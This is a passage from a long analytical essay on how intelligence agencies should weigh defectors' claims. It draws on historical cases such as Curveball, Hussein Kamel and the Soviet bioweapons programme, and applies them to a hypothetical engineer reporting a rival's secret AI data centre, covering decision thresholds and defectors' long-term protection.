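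An agency that rejects an honest source seldom discovers its mistake, because it never learns what she would have said. The CIA's 1976 study of the Nosenko affair reports that the Soviet officer Oleg Penkovsky had so much trouble getting American officials to take him on that he wrote to the Queen and President Eisenhower. It adds that "nobody knows" how many more Soviet sources the agency might have gained by treating volunteers better. Rejection can also lead to the source's imprisonment or death.

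Accepting a false defector can do damage for years. Florentino Aspillaga, a Cuban intelligence officer who defected in 1987, told the CIA that dozens of the Cubans it thought it had recruited were working for Cuba. Some had passed polygraphs. A false AI defector could exaggerate a rival's progress, learn what the agency doesn't know from the questions it asks, and then take a job at a laboratory.

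How much proof officers need should depend on what they plan to do. Suppose, as another invented example, that ignoring a real data centre would be nine times as bad as wasting satellite time on an imaginary one. Looking is then worthwhile once the probability passes 1/(1 + 9), or 10 percent. If a false public accusation would be nine times as bad as wrongly staying silent, the threshold for making one is 90 percent. At 73 percent, the agency should keep watching the site but say nothing publicly. Access to secrets or to a job in a sensitive laboratory should depend on a separate judgement about the engineer herself, which the electricity data barely affect.

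An agency could believe the engineer about the six halls, doubt her about the planned model and suspend judgement on why she came. CIA officers in the 1960s rarely kept such judgements apart. The study found that they sorted defectors into good and bad, with little in between, and that the agency had no written criteria for judging whether a Soviet defector was genuine. Nosenko lied about his rank, among other things, but he did so to hide his failures and make himself seem more important.

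Written criteria would help, as would assigning someone to disagree. Heuer thought that once serious doubts arose about the case against Nosenko, the division handling him should have told an officer to assume he was innocent and see how well the evidence fitted. Three officers with different views eventually did something similar. They reviewed the file under a rule that if any of them called an anomaly important, the other two had to address it. They reduced hundreds of discrepancies to 14, and by January 1969 all three were more willing to accept him, though one still voted against doing so.

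An agency can also overcorrect and become too trusting. An introductory note to Heuer's article suggests that clearing Nosenko contributed to years of reluctance to suspect Ames. Officers who have just wronged an honest defector will want to believe the next one, so the person assigned to disagree should sometimes have to argue that a convincing source is false.

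## Using the account in policy decisions

By the time a defector's claim reaches a president or prime minister, it is usually a line or two in a briefing. Officers have shortened it, translated it and combined it with other reports, and any of them may have left out a caveat without noticing. The hypothetical engineer's account of the hidden data centre could change like this.

| Stage | Wording | Doubt lost |
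|---|---|---|
| Interview note | She connected six halls, saw four more on a plan, and heard from colleagues that the laboratory would train a very large model there | None |
| Summary | An insider reports a 50,000-chip site for training a very large model | She knows six halls at first hand, and the model is hearsay |
| Translation for an ally | An insider reports that the site is training a very large model | The training was only planned |
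| Ally's report in return | A second service reports the same site | Both reports come from her |
| Briefing | Several sources confirm that the rival is training its largest model in secret | Nobody has confirmed any training |
| Public speech | The rival is secretly building an AI to dominate the world | Nobody knows what the model is for |

Doubts can be lost along this chain without anyone lying. The final reader could still recover them by checking the interview note or sending someone to question the engineer again. American officials could do neither with Curveball, the Iraqi fabricator whose claims helped make the case for the 2003 war.

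### Curveball's hundred reports

Curveball was a chemical engineer who sought asylum in Germany. He told German intelligence officers that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile plants, that one plant had started production by 1997, and that he had been present in 1998 when an accident killed 12 workers. The Germans passed his account to the US Defense Department's human-intelligence service, which sent out almost 100 reports based on it between January 2000 and September 2001. These details come from the *Case Study* of Iraq (2005) by the WMD Commission, a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb.

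The Germans would not let American officers debrief Curveball, saying he refused to talk to Americans and spoke no English. An American official did meet him in May 2000, to find out whether he had been exposed to a biological agent in the accident he described. Curveball spoke excellent English at the meeting and had a bad hangover. The tests for exposure were inconclusive.

The Defense Department's officers considered themselves a "conduit" and didn't try to vet him, because they thought that was the analysts' job. The analysts could judge whether his story was consistent and technically possible, but they had no way to find out whether he had worked where he said. According to a line in the commission's report, highlighted in the Federation of American Scientists' *How Did U.S. Assess Iraqi Bioweapon Production?*, American contractors copied the design he described and found that it worked.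 This was evidence that someone could build such a plant, but it didn't help establish whether Iraq had.

Early warnings about Curveball came in 2001, when the Germans described him as "out of control" and at one point could not find him. That year, two foreign services noticed that satellite images showed a wall across the route he said the trailers took. CIA analysts suggested that Iraq might have put up a temporary wall to fool satellites. In April 2002 another foreign service said it was inclined to believe much of his reporting but found some of his behaviour typical of fabricators.

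None of this appeared in the National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, the agencies' joint assessment. It stated with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons, and attributed the mobile plants to multiple sources. Three people besides Curveball had each reported such plants once, but the Defense Department had already declared one of them a fabricator. The estimate also called Curveball "credible". The analysts apparently meant that his story was technically plausible, but an ordinary reader would have thought they trusted him.

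### How the warnings stopped short of Colin Powell

In the autumn of 2002, a CIA division chief asked a German intelligence representative over lunch for access to Curveball. The division chief recalled the representative saying that Curveball was "crazy" and might be a fabricator, and that the German service would deny this if asked publicly. The division chief passed the warning on but thought it was "no big deal", because he assumed the agency had other good sources on the mobile plants.

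One of his subordinates argued at a CIA meeting on 19 December that nobody should rely on Curveball. She had noticed that Curveball became less helpful once he had the equivalent of a green card and no longer needed help to settle in Germany. A weapons analyst argued just as hard that he was reliable. The official who had called the meeting then wrote a summary to brief the CIA's deputy director, John McLaughlin. It began with an "exhaustive review" that had found Curveball credible, and mentioned only near the end that the Germans might be downgrading him.

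On 27 January 2003 the CIA's station in Germany warned that nobody had been able to verify Curveball's information. Nine days later Colin Powell, the secretary of state, presented the claim about the mobile plants to the UN Security Council. He had spent days at CIA headquarters trying to remove doubtful material from his speech. According to the National Security Archive, both major American investigations traced the claim mainly to Curveball.

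The division chief says he warned McLaughlin in person and mentioned problems with the German reporting to George Tenet, the CIA's director, by phone the night before the speech. Both men deny this. The WMD Commission was confident that some doubts had reached McLaughlin, but not that he had heard them in full. It found that criticism of Curveball became milder when people wrote it down and as it moved up the agency.

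The commission found no evidence that politicians had pressed analysts to change their conclusions. But people can anticipate what their superiors want without being told. An Energy Department analyst denied any pressure but admitted that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say that Iraq was not rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion, investigators in Iraq learned that Curveball's employer had dismissed him in 1995 and that he had been abroad during the supposed accident. By October 2003 they thought his account was "all false". The CIA did not recall his reports until May 2004. Some analysts said this was partly because managers worried about how recalling them would look to the agency's leaders and the White House.

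The CIA suspected that he had lied to get asylum. In 2011 he told The Guardian that he had lied to bring down Saddam Hussein.

*Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'*, in the Los Angeles Times, quotes the commission as saying that having no human sources is better than "being seduced by a human source who is telling lies". That is a fair criticism of what happened in 2002, but earlier ignorance had helped cause the mistake. American agencies had badly underestimated Iraq's nuclear and biological programmes before the 1991 Gulf War. Determined not to be fooled again, analysts came to treat missing evidence as a sign that Iraq was hiding its programmes well.

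### What Hussein Kamel said about destroyed weapons

Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, ran Iraq's weapons industries before he defected to Jordan in August 1995. On 22 August he spoke for about three hours to Rolf Ekeus, the chief UN weapons inspector, and two colleagues. According to UNSCOM's *Note for the File*, the inspectors' record of the interview, Kamel said that Iraq had destroyed all its biological and chemical weapons and missiles, and that he himself had ordered the chemical weapons destroyed. When asked about nuclear work, he said it was not continuing.

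By Kamel's account, Iraq had destroyed its weapons but kept the means to make more. He said that it still had blueprints on microfilm, and that Saddam's guards were hiding two Russian missile launchers and computer disks on the nuclear programme. When an inspector asked why Iraq would keep launchers without missiles, Kamel called it the first step back to production.

American officials later cited Kamel to make a different point. In August 2002 Vice President Dick Cheney said that Iraq had resumed its efforts to get nuclear weapons, and cited the testimony of defectors including Saddam's son-in-law. Kamel had been killed six years earlier, soon after he went home. According to Democracy Now!, President Bush in October and Powell in February also cited him. They were more careful than Cheney and spoke only of what Iraq had admitted after the defection, but neither said that Kamel had also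 described the weapons as destroyed. FAIR's *Star Witness on Iraq Said Weapons Were Destroyed* describes how Newsweek revealed this in its issue of 3 March 2003, less than three weeks before the invasion. FAIR's headline, which suited opponents of the war, left out the blueprints and launchers.

Officials had reasons to doubt Kamel on this point. He gave inconsistent answers about whether the destruction came before or after inspectors arrived, and the inspectors had found few traces of it. In Middle East Quarterly's interview *Rolf Ekeus*, Ekeus said after the defection that he lacked conclusive evidence about some chemical agents that Iraq claimed to have destroyed secretly. Kamel's word was not proof, but officials who relied on him as a witness to Iraqi deception owed their audience the rest of his testimony. American investigators supported his main point after the war, concluding that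 Iraq had probably destroyed its biological agents in 1991 and 1992, and its chemical stockpile in 1991.

Kamel also warned the inspectors about Khidir Hamza, a former Iraqi nuclear scientist, whom he called "a professional liar". In 2002, Hamza testified to the US Senate about Iraq's nuclear ambitions. Kamel may have had a grudge against him, but the senators should have known that one of their government's favourite defectors had called another a liar.

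### Why few people believed in the Soviet programme

Curveball's false story fitted what Western officials expected, while the true story of the Soviet biological weapons programme did not. Moscow had signed and helped to sponsor the 1972 treaty banning such weapons. The United States had given up its own in 1969, and many people concluded that those weapons had never worked.

The CIA contributed to this view by judging in 1969 that the Soviet military was sceptical about biological weapons. Smithson, in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*, calls the agency "far off the mark". This is a little harsh, because by her own account Soviet commanders had lost some interest in such weapons by the late 1960s, and the decree that began the modern programme came in 1971. Continuing to trust the old judgement was perhaps the worse mistake.

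In 1979 anthrax killed dozens of people in Sverdlovsk, downwind of a military laboratory. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. In 1981 Washington accused the Soviet Union of supplying toxin weapons in Southeast Asia, partly on the word of refugees, but scientists later found that much of the suspicious "yellow rain" was bee droppings. That weak public accusation gave scientists another reason to be cautious about Sverdlovsk, and made it harder to get them to consider that the military laboratory was responsible.

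Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a laboratory in the programme, asked for asylum at the British embassy in Paris in October 1989. Christopher Davis, a British intelligence officer who helped debrief him, recalled in Frontline's *Dr. Christopher Davis* that analysts had worked "on a background of skepticism" through the 1980s. They already suspected a large programme but knew little about the weapons. Pasechnik told them the programme included plague and smallpox intended for use against whole populations.

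Britain and the United States raised this privately instead of announcing it. Their ambassadors protested in Moscow on 14 May 1990, and American leaders raised the matter again at meetings that summer. Hoffman (2010), in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, published the internal Soviet documents. The Soviet foreign ministry had suggested a little more openness in January 1990, but the defence minister had blocked it. In August the foreign minister was still assuring the Americans that there were no biological weapons.

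After long negotiations, a team of 12 British and American experts visited four sites in January 1991. Soviet staff had removed equipment and cleaned the rooms. At one site Davis asked about dents in the steel door of a test chamber, and his hosts said workmen had used a hammer to make the door fit. The visitors also saw fermenters far larger than defensive research would need. Staff at a Siberian laboratory said they were working with smallpox, which international rules confined to one laboratory in Moscow and one in Atlanta.

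These observations fitted Pasechnik's account much better than the official one, though none of them proved that the Soviet Union had weapons. Ken Alibek, a senior manager of the programme, had accompanied the visitors to all four sites and given evasive answers. He defected to the United States in 1992 and further confirmed Pasechnik's account.

Frank Malinoski, an American on the team, blamed the earlier disbelief partly on secrecy, because the agencies had never explained their evidence to scientists or the public. Believing a defector is of limited use if nobody acts on what he said. In Frontline's *Frank Malinoski*, Malinoski also regretted that the two governments did not press harder after the visits, when Washington was busy with the Gulf War and Moscow was demanding to inspect American laboratories in return.

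### What Alibek knew and what he had heard

American agencies thought Alibek exaggerated how much the Soviet Union could make, or had made. Visits to the factories later supported him on capacity. One building at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, could have produced 300 tonnes of anthrax in ten months, according to Smithson. But the visits could not settle how much the Soviet Union had made, because capacity does not show output.

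Some of Alibek's later claims are much weaker. Philip Russell, a retired army doctor who worked on smallpox defences for the Bush administration, thought Alibek had first-hand knowledge of Soviet anthrax. But he told the Los Angeles Times, in *Selling the threat of bioterrorism*, that the claim about putting Ebola genes into smallpox was "probably not true" and that Alibek sometimes presented hearsay as fact. The newspaper also questioned Alibek's claims about Iraqi weapons. Smithson, who has interviewed more than a hundred Soviet bioweapons scientists, writes only that a cross between smallpox and Ebola "may" have succeeded.

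Alibek had a financial interest in being alarming. His memoir, *Biohazard*, recounts that before he left Russia, an intermediary told him he could work in America as a paid consultant on biological defence. By the Los Angeles Times' count, he and organisations that hired him later received about $28 million in federal grants and contracts. The money doesn't make him a liar, since a real expert on Soviet weapons was an obvious person to hire. But because he stood to gain, officials should have asked how he knew each new thing he told them, even after he had been right about so much.

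### False alarms that feed an arms programme

Disbelief let the Soviet programme grow for years, and Soviet belief in a false threat may have helped it grow too. In the late 1960s, a US deception campaign hinted at a secret American germ-weapons programme. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* reports that Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who wrote a history of the Soviet effort, think this may have strengthened Moscow's belief that the Americans had never stopped such work. They add that such a false belief may have led to a massive expansion of Soviet anthrax work, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012).

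Alibek describes how such a belief could survive contrary evidence. In December 1991 he toured American sites with a Soviet delegation and saw no sign of a weapons programme. His superiors, who ran the Soviet programme, added to the delegation's ten-page report a summary claiming that the visit had proved the Americans had one. The report and summary went to the Kremlin with a recommendation to continue offensive research.

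### Claims that a rival is close to a decisive AI system

In debates about AI, a decisive system is so far ahead of all others that its owner could gain lasting military or economic dominance. A claim that a rival is close to one is harder to check than a claim about trucks, because it is partly a forecast. Experts with full access to the hypothetical engineer's laboratory might still disagree about what its next model will be able to do. Andrew Lohn testified in 2026 that leading models are starting to give an advantage in cybersecurity, which is a narrower claim that testers can examine.

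The same alarming estimate can support different policies. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach human-level AI first. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang opposed this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) because a rival might attack such a project. They expected states to threaten sabotage, from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres, to deter one another from seeking dominance. Others would take a rival's progress as a reason to negotiate limits while both sides still have something to lose.

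Companies also use these estimates. In March 2025 OpenAI, which stood to gain from the rule it was requesting, told the White House that the AI race would effectively be over if Chinese developers had free use of data while American ones could not train on copyrighted work. A high estimate of China's abilities can also be an argument for relaxing controls. Nvidia gained from such an estimate in December 2025, when President Trump agreed to let it sell its H200 chips to China. Bloomberg reported that officials saw less risk in the sale because Huawei already offered comparable systems.

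A frightening account could also benefit its source, by bringing the engineer quicker protection for her family or a job in an American laboratory, and a security official who passes it on may get a bigger budget. An American engineer who told Beijing that a laboratory in California was months from dominance would find officials there who could benefit in similar ways. These incentives don't show that a claim is false, but an agency should list what each person in the chain would gain if leaders believed it, and ask for comment from someone who would gain if leaders didn't believe it.

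### How much confidence each action needs

A government can require a higher probability that a defector's claim is true before it takes a more dangerous action. If acting on a false claim would do harm F, and failing to act on a true one would do harm M, acting does less harm on average once the probability that the claim is true exceeds F/(F + M). The earlier thresholds of 10 percent for watching the site and 90 percent for a public accusation follow from this formula.

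The ratios behind this table are judgements, and another government might reasonably choose different ones.

| Action | F compared with M | Least confidence | Corroboration | The engineer's data centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Further collection | One ninth | 10% | None | Justified on her report alone, at 40% |
| Private approach to the home state | Equal | 50% | One line of evidence that does not come from her | Justified at 73%, with the electricity data |
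| Demand for an inspection | 3 times | 75% | Two such lines, at least one of them technical | Not yet |
| Public accusation | 9 times | 90% | The same, with evidence the state can publish without exposing her | No |
| Use of force | 99 times | 99% | Direct evidence of an imminent attack, examined by people outside the agency | No |

The 40 and 73 percent figures come from the earlier calculation of how likely the site is to exist, given the engineer's report and the local electricity data. At 40 percent, the receiving state should point satellites at the suspected site and look for other sources. At 73 percent, a diplomat could quietly ask the home state about it. Asking would give the home state time to hide evidence, as Soviet officials did when they cleaned their laboratories in the months after the private protest. The home state could switch off the chips or move the work, though it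 would struggle to hide the building and its power lines. To protect the engineer's relatives, the diplomat should also wait until satellite images could explain how his government knew, or ask about several sites at once.

No AI treaty yet gives anyone a right to inspect, so the home state could refuse a demand for an inspection.

Policymakers need the probability of the claim that their action depends on. The 73 percent is the chance that the data centre exists, and the existence of a secret data centre does not justify bombing it. Suppose analysts think there is a 50 percent chance that such a site would train the rival's most advanced model and, if it did, a 10 percent chance that the model would be decisive. The chance of all three is 0.73 × 0.5 × 0.1, or about 4 percent. Even a 99 percent chance would not make an attack lawful, because the UN Charter allows force only in self-defence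 or with the Security Council's approval, and training a model is not an armed attack. Sabotage that destroys equipment or endangers staff should meet the same standard as a missile strike.

Speeding up one's own programme is risky even though it attacks nobody. The rival will probably notice and speed up as well, and neither side can easily slow down afterwards. A government should therefore be at least as confident about the rival's progress before speeding up as it would be about one building before demanding an inspection.

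### Objections to fixed thresholds

Fixed thresholds imply more precision than the estimates have. The engineer's 73 percent is just below the 75 needed for an inspection demand, a difference too small for analysts to measure. If they doubled their guess of how often someone like her would make a false report, the figure would fall to 57 percent. That would still be high enough for a private approach but not for an inspection demand, so the advice would stay the same. When a small change in the assumptions would change the advice, officials should say so and choose the action that is easier to reverse.

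A published threshold can also affect the estimates it is compared with. An analyst who wants an inspection may unconsciously raise her estimate just above the threshold, and a rival could try to hide enough evidence to keep the estimate just below it. Having one team estimate the probability and another set the threshold would help limit the analyst's bias. Keeping the exact numbers secret would make it harder for the rival to stay just below the threshold, but also harder for the public to question the numbers.

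Another objection is that some threats are too terrible for such patience. After the attacks of September 2001, Cheney reportedly argued that if there was a one percent chance of terrorists getting a nuclear weapon, the government had to respond as if it were certain. The formula does lower the threshold for action as the harm of inaction rises. But it also raises the threshold as the harm of acting wrongly rises, and a mistaken strike on a nuclear-armed rival could be just as catastrophic. A one percent chance of disaster is a good reason to collect more information urgently, but not to start a war that carries a greater risk.

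Thresholds are perhaps most useful as defaults that leaders can depart from if they write down why. The agencies that were sure of Iraq's weapons in 2002 had no direct access to their main source. Under such a rule, someone would at least have had to explain why indirect access was good enough.

### Who answers for a wrong decision

The WMD Commission had trouble finding out who knew what about Curveball, because much of the dissent was spoken. McLaughlin's assistant did not remember one of the meetings he had held about Curveball, though an email showed that it took place. The officer who doubted Curveball remembered telling James Pavitt, the head of CIA operations, about her doubts, and him answering that analysts should make such judgements. Pavitt remembered no such meeting. If she had been able to attach a signed dissent to the claim, it would have appeared in the draft of Powell's speech,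 and there would have been no need to rely on people's memories.

A source note should likewise accompany the claim. For the engineer, it might read: "One defector, who saw six of ten halls in January. Our officers have questioned her. Electricity data indicate that the site exists, but we have no other evidence of the planned model. She is seeking asylum." The note is short enough for a presidential briefing, which is already secret, and it doesn't identify anyone. An editor who removes it should have to sign for the change. A public speech can't include the note, but the speaker should read it first.

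Agencies also need to recall reports that turn out to be false. In May 2002 the Defense Department issued a notice that another source on the mobile plants, an associate of an Iraqi exile group, was a fabricator. It did not withdraw his report or attach the notice to it. Analysts began using the report again two months later, and it went into both the October estimate and Powell's speech. An official who knew about the notice attended two meetings on the speech but did not realise that a passage in it came from this source.

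By 2005 the department had started attaching such warnings electronically, but American agencies still had no system for tracing which finished papers were based on a bad report. A recall should reach everyone who received the claim, including allies and any official who has repeated it in public. If the engineer's account of the planned model proved wrong, the government should correct the claim as publicly as it made it.

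Responsibility should follow the work each person did, so collectors answer for checking the source, analysts for what they infer, and political leaders for the decision and what they tell the public. Hiding a known doubt should end a career, but an honest mistake on thin evidence shouldn't, or analysts will hedge every sentence. The engineer answers only for being honest about what she knew and how she knew it. If she was, she bears no blame for a war that others started based on her account.

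Little of this happened after Iraq. Tenet resigned in 2004 and received the Presidential Medal of Freedom that December. Powell, who had not heard the warnings, called the speech a blot on his record. The commission published a detailed account of the agencies' failures, but the president had not authorised it to examine how political leaders used the intelligence. A Senate committee examined this in 2008, five years after the invasion, and found that the leaders' statements about biological weapons had broadly matched what the agencies had told them.

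The Soviet documents on biological weapons became public largely because Vitaly Katayev, a Communist Party official, collected papers and later gave them to an American archive. A government that secretly acts on a defector's word could choose a reviewer beforehand, give that person the original recordings, and set a date for publishing as much of the findings as it safely can.

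## Long-term support, protection and remedies for broken promises

A government may finish with a defector's information within a year, but she may need its help for the rest of her life. She has left behind her career, her savings and most of her relatives, and her home state may still want to punish her decades later.

### Why a state owes a defector anything

The simplest reason for a state to provide long-term support is that it promised to. If an officer told the hypothetical engineer that the state would pay her rent for ten years, it should pay even if her information about the data centre proves less useful than hoped, because the officer could have made the payment depend on results and didn't.

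People can also acquire a claim without an explicit promise if they give something up because of what officials led them to expect. If officials assure the engineer that someone will look after her, and she then misses her flight home, they have helped to cut off her return. A related legal rule, estoppel, can stop someone from going back on an assurance that another person reasonably acted on.

The best reason for a state to protect a defector it has questioned is that the questioning makes her a target. The danger has little to do with how useful she was, because her home state can't tell which of her answers mattered and may want to punish her for talking at all.

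Finally, a state that gains from a defector's knowledge ought to share some of the gain with her. This is the only reason that weakens if her information turns out to be worthless.

A defector who deliberately lies has no claim to a reward offered for the truth. Germany reportedly kept paying the fabricator Curveball €3,000 a month until 2008, years after his story had collapsed. Those payments were indefensible as a reward. But even a defector who lied may need protection from assassins, and his wife and children may not have lied.

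| What the state may owe | Main reason | If the information is worthless | If she knowingly lied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, with a new identity if she wants one | The state helped to put her in danger | No change | Lasts as long as the danger |
| A basic income | She gave up her livelihood | No change | Can fall to what any refugee receives |
| A reward | Promise and benefit | Only what officials promised without conditions | Nothing |
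| Work in her field | She gave up her career, and the state may restrict her | No change | Officials need not recommend her |
| Medical and psychological care | The strain of leaving and of questioning | No change | Ordinary public care |
| Help for relatives | Her defection endangers them | No change | No change |
| Freedom to speak and publish | It was already her right | No change | No change |

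Agencies don't always keep rewards separate from other support. In The Cipher Brief's *The Dangerous Business of Exfiltrating Spies*, Joseph Augustyn, who used to run the CIA's resettlement centre, described PL-110, the American power to admit defectors, as a way to reward people according to their contribution. He also said that the CIA is responsible for all of them for life, and that it had several hundred open cases. A defector who loses her job would want to know whether the agency's help depends on how much she contributed.

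### What the Senate heard in 1987

In October 1987, two years after Vitaly Yurchenko walked out on the CIA and returned to Moscow, a Senate subcommittee under Sam Nunn held three days of hearings on how the government treated Soviet-bloc defectors. The CIA looked after senior defectors it found useful, but the subcommittee's staff found a "vacuum" for most of the others. According to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Tightens Watch on Soviet Defectors*, the failures were particularly serious for scientists and other private citizens.

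Some defectors had spent years in odd jobs, and officials had never questioned others at all. Soviet newspapers often said that America squeezed defectors like lemons and threw them away. The Christian Science Monitor wrote that, according to the staff, most seemed to wish the Americans had squeezed them "a little more". Many wanted someone to use what they knew.

William Webster, then the CIA's director, told senators that doctors and professors who defected lost their self-respect when they couldn't practise or teach for lack of American credentials. He added that foreign agents harassed some defectors with letters and phone calls. William Odom, who ran the National Security Agency, described two Army programmes that hired defectors to study the Soviet army, but said he had also met "genuine hostility" to émigrés' views. He said many American scholars saw the Soviet Union as much more benign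 than émigrés did. The last day's witness list in the CIA's *Defector Hearings* (1987) included a former Soviet diplomat, a former party official and an army sergeant who had defected in Afghanistan.

Webster said that he had already assigned many more officers to the work. But when Augustyn took over the resettlement centre in 1999, he found it "a little bit in disarray". Denson and Wolman (2023), writing in 1843 magazine, reported that George Tenet, then the CIA's director, had heard that defectors were faring badly and asked for a review of cases going back decades. One woman from eastern Europe, whose teeth had been kicked in while she was working for the CIA, had a menial job because her allowance was so small. Augustyn more than doubled it. Most of what the public knows about the programme comes from Augustyn, who has an interest in describing his own repairs favourably, although his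 account of that woman doesn't flatter the agency.

An AI specialist could still fall into the gap that the senators found. If she were an ordinary researcher with a few useful facts, an agency might question her for a week and then leave her case to the immigration service, even though her home state might treat her as a traitor.

### Attacks on defectors abroad

Sergei Skripal, a Russian military intelligence officer, spied for Britain until Russia jailed him. Russia released him in a prisoner exchange in 2010, and he settled in Salisbury under his own name. In March 2018 Russian agents smeared Novichok, a nerve agent, on his front door handle. He and his daughter Yulia nearly died. Four months later Dawn Sturgess, who had no connection with him, was poisoned by Novichok from a bottle disguised as perfume at her partner's flat, and she died on 8 July.

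The Dawn Sturgess Inquiry, which reported in December 2025, called the evidence of Russian state responsibility overwhelming. Its chair thought that Moscow had wanted a public show of power as well as revenge. Westminster Brief's *Dawn Sturgess Inquiry* reports that he also found failings in how British officials had managed Skripal, but accepted their assessment of the danger and agreed that Skripal had not needed a new identity. He thought a new identity would have been reasonable only if the risk of assassination on British soil had been high. Sturgess's family, quoted in The Independent, said that nobody had assessed the risk adequately and that the report left them with unanswered questions.

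The chair was right to judge officials by what they knew at the time, but they knew that Russian agents had murdered another defector, Alexander Litvinenko, in London in 2006. Skripal said in a statement that he had turned down a change of name because nobody had suggested he needed one. Officials who offer a defector a choice should explain the danger and update the defector when it changes.

A defector who insists on living openly may also endanger the people around her. A neighbour or a delivery driver could have touched the nerve agent on Skripal's door. The state still has to protect these people, perhaps with cameras and a police force that knows who the defector is.

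New names also fail to protect some defectors. Maxim Kuzminov, a Russian pilot who flew his helicopter to Ukraine in 2023, was living in Spain under a false name when gunmen killed him the next year. He had reportedly been in touch with a former girlfriend. The family of Oleg Smolenkov, a former Kremlin aide, bought a house in Virginia with nearly $1 million of CIA money, and the agency then discovered that the couple's real names were on the deed. Augustyn told Denson and Wolman that some defectors refuse a new identity because "your name is all you have left in life".

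### Pressure on relatives at home

In 2017 a group working for the Chinese government flew an elderly man from China to the United States to press his son, a former official living in New Jersey, to go home. Someone later left a note at the son's house saying his wife and children would be all right if he went back and served ten years in prison. In 2023 a federal jury in Brooklyn convicted three men over the campaign. In 2025 Hong Kong police charged the father of Anna Kwok, an activist in Washington, with trying to deal with money from an insurance policy he had bought for her when she was a small child.

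These exiles were a former official and an activist, not defectors with technical secrets. A state that goes to this trouble over them would presumably do at least as much over an engineer from a secret AI project.

The Hong Kong case also shows that some kinds of help can endanger relatives. Sending money to the hypothetical engineer's parents could give the police a reason to arrest them, and a public appeal on their behalf could confirm that she defected. The receiving state can offer visas to relatives who manage to leave, pay for lawyers where that is safe, and raise a case privately with the home state once it knows about the defection, but it can't promise that any of this will work.

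The CIA sometimes tells defectors not to contact their mothers or brothers. "That life, effectively, is gone," Augustyn told The Cipher Brief. Silence probably protects some families, and it prevents the kind of slip that may have killed Kuzminov, but it also leaves parents not knowing whether their child is alive. Unless contact would endanger somebody else, the defector should decide after officials explain the risk.

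### A career that reveals who she is

One of Augustyn's former colleagues described what often happened to defectors' careers: "These guys were nuclear scientists, then they're delivering pizza in Topeka." The problem is worse for an AI engineer because her work can identify her. She might be one of a few dozen people who have connected tens of thousands of chips in a particular way. If she publishes on the same subject under a new name, her old colleagues could recognise the ideas, and software that compares writing styles might identify her from her prose. If she speaks at a conference, a former colleague could be in the room.

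A defector who takes a new identity also can't use her degree, her papers or her references. Nor can she wait for the danger to pass before resuming her career, because AI methods improve too quickly. If the computation needed for a given result keeps halving every eight months, the best methods will be eight times as efficient after two years (2^(24/8)), and an engineer who has spent those years in hiding will have missed most of what her profession learned.

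Security officials may want to keep a defector out of AI laboratories. She might be a planted agent, her former employer could sue a company that uses its secrets, and a hostile intelligence service could find her through her job. These risks are good reasons to restrict particular tasks for a limited time, but they don't justify a general ban on AI work. A ban would deprive her of her only trade and do little to stop leaks, since she could write down what she knows at home.

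A state that restricts a defector's work for its own security should compensate her for the income she loses. If she could earn $200,000 a year as a network engineer and the restriction leaves her with a $70,000 job, the state owes her the $130,000 difference every year until the restriction ends. This is fair, and it makes officials consider whether each extra month of restriction is worth the money.

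She might work for a government body that tests AI systems, where her name need not appear on anything. She could also teach, or build networks for hospitals or weather forecasting. Officials could vouch for her qualifications without explaining them, as Augustyn did when he persuaded a university to admit a defector's child who had no school records. If she prefers to publish under her own name, the state should warn her of the risks but let her do it, and help with her security.

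The host state may ask a defector to keep quiet about its secrets, such as her questioners' names, but it has no similar claim on her opinions or life story. She should also be free to correct a minister who misquotes her, since she may first learn from a speech how the government used her account.

Rival states have treated their recruits no better. William Martin and Bernon Mitchell, two American government codebreakers, defected to the Soviet Union in 1960. Martin lived there under a new name, came to regret the move and tried to return, but the United States refused him. He died in Mexico in 1987. An American engineer who accepted an apartment and a laboratory in Beijing would have little to rely on if the people running the laboratory lost interest.

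### What John and Jane Doe say the CIA promised

The best-known dispute over a broken promise, *Tenet v. Doe*, reached the US Supreme Court in 2005. A husband and wife using the names John and Jane Doe said that the CIA had promised them security for life and then stopped helping. The government neither confirmed nor denied their account, and Chief Justice William Rehnquist's opinion (2005) took the facts from their complaint, so these remain allegations.

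John Doe was a senior diplomat for a country hostile to the United States during the Cold War. While he and his wife were posted to a third country, they asked someone attached to the American embassy to help them defect. According to *Response to Petition for Writ of Certiorari*, by their lawyers Hale and Alaniz, CIA officers kept them in a safe house for nearly 12 hours, long enough to make it dangerous to return to their own embassy without an explanation. The officers then pressed them to go back to their post and spy, promising that the CIA would later bring them to America and "ensure financial and personal security for life". They said the law required the CIA to provide this support.

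The couple spied for some years, then moved to Seattle with new names and became American citizens. The CIA paid them $27,000 a year, according to JURIST's *Supreme Court says secrecy requirement stops former spies suing CIA for support* (2005). The agency also helped John Doe find a job. The stipend fell as his salary rose, and he eventually agreed to do without it while he was working.

In 1997 his employer merged with another company and laid him off. He was no longer young, his résumé was false, and the CIA restricted the jobs he could take. His lawyers say that it also refused to talk to employers on his behalf, though it had done so before. When the couple asked for money, they waited nearly four months for a letter, which thanked them and said there were no funds. An official later gave a different reason, that the benefits they had already received were adequate for their services.

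The Does based their claim on a promise and on the danger they had accepted, while the CIA, by their account, was considering the value of what it had received.

The couple appealed to the director, but the agency would not show their lawyers the rules for appeals, even though the lawyers had security clearances. An agency lawyer told them by phone or in person that a deputy had rejected the appeal. They then appealed to the Helms Panel, a group of former CIA officials, which considered their written statement without hearing them in person. Hale and Alaniz say that the director then offered benefits for up to a year if the couple gave up all their claims, but in his opinion, Rehnquist wrote only that both appeals failed. When the lawyers mentioned going to court, someone at the agency reportedly asked how they would get around *Totten*.

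### How the courts ruled

In *Totten*, a Supreme Court case from the 1870s, William Lloyd's estate sued for money that it said President Lincoln had agreed to pay Lloyd for spying on the Confederacy. The justices refused to hear the claim, reasoning that both sides to a secret agreement must have understood that neither would ever speak of it. American courts have since turned away suits that depend on a secret espionage agreement.

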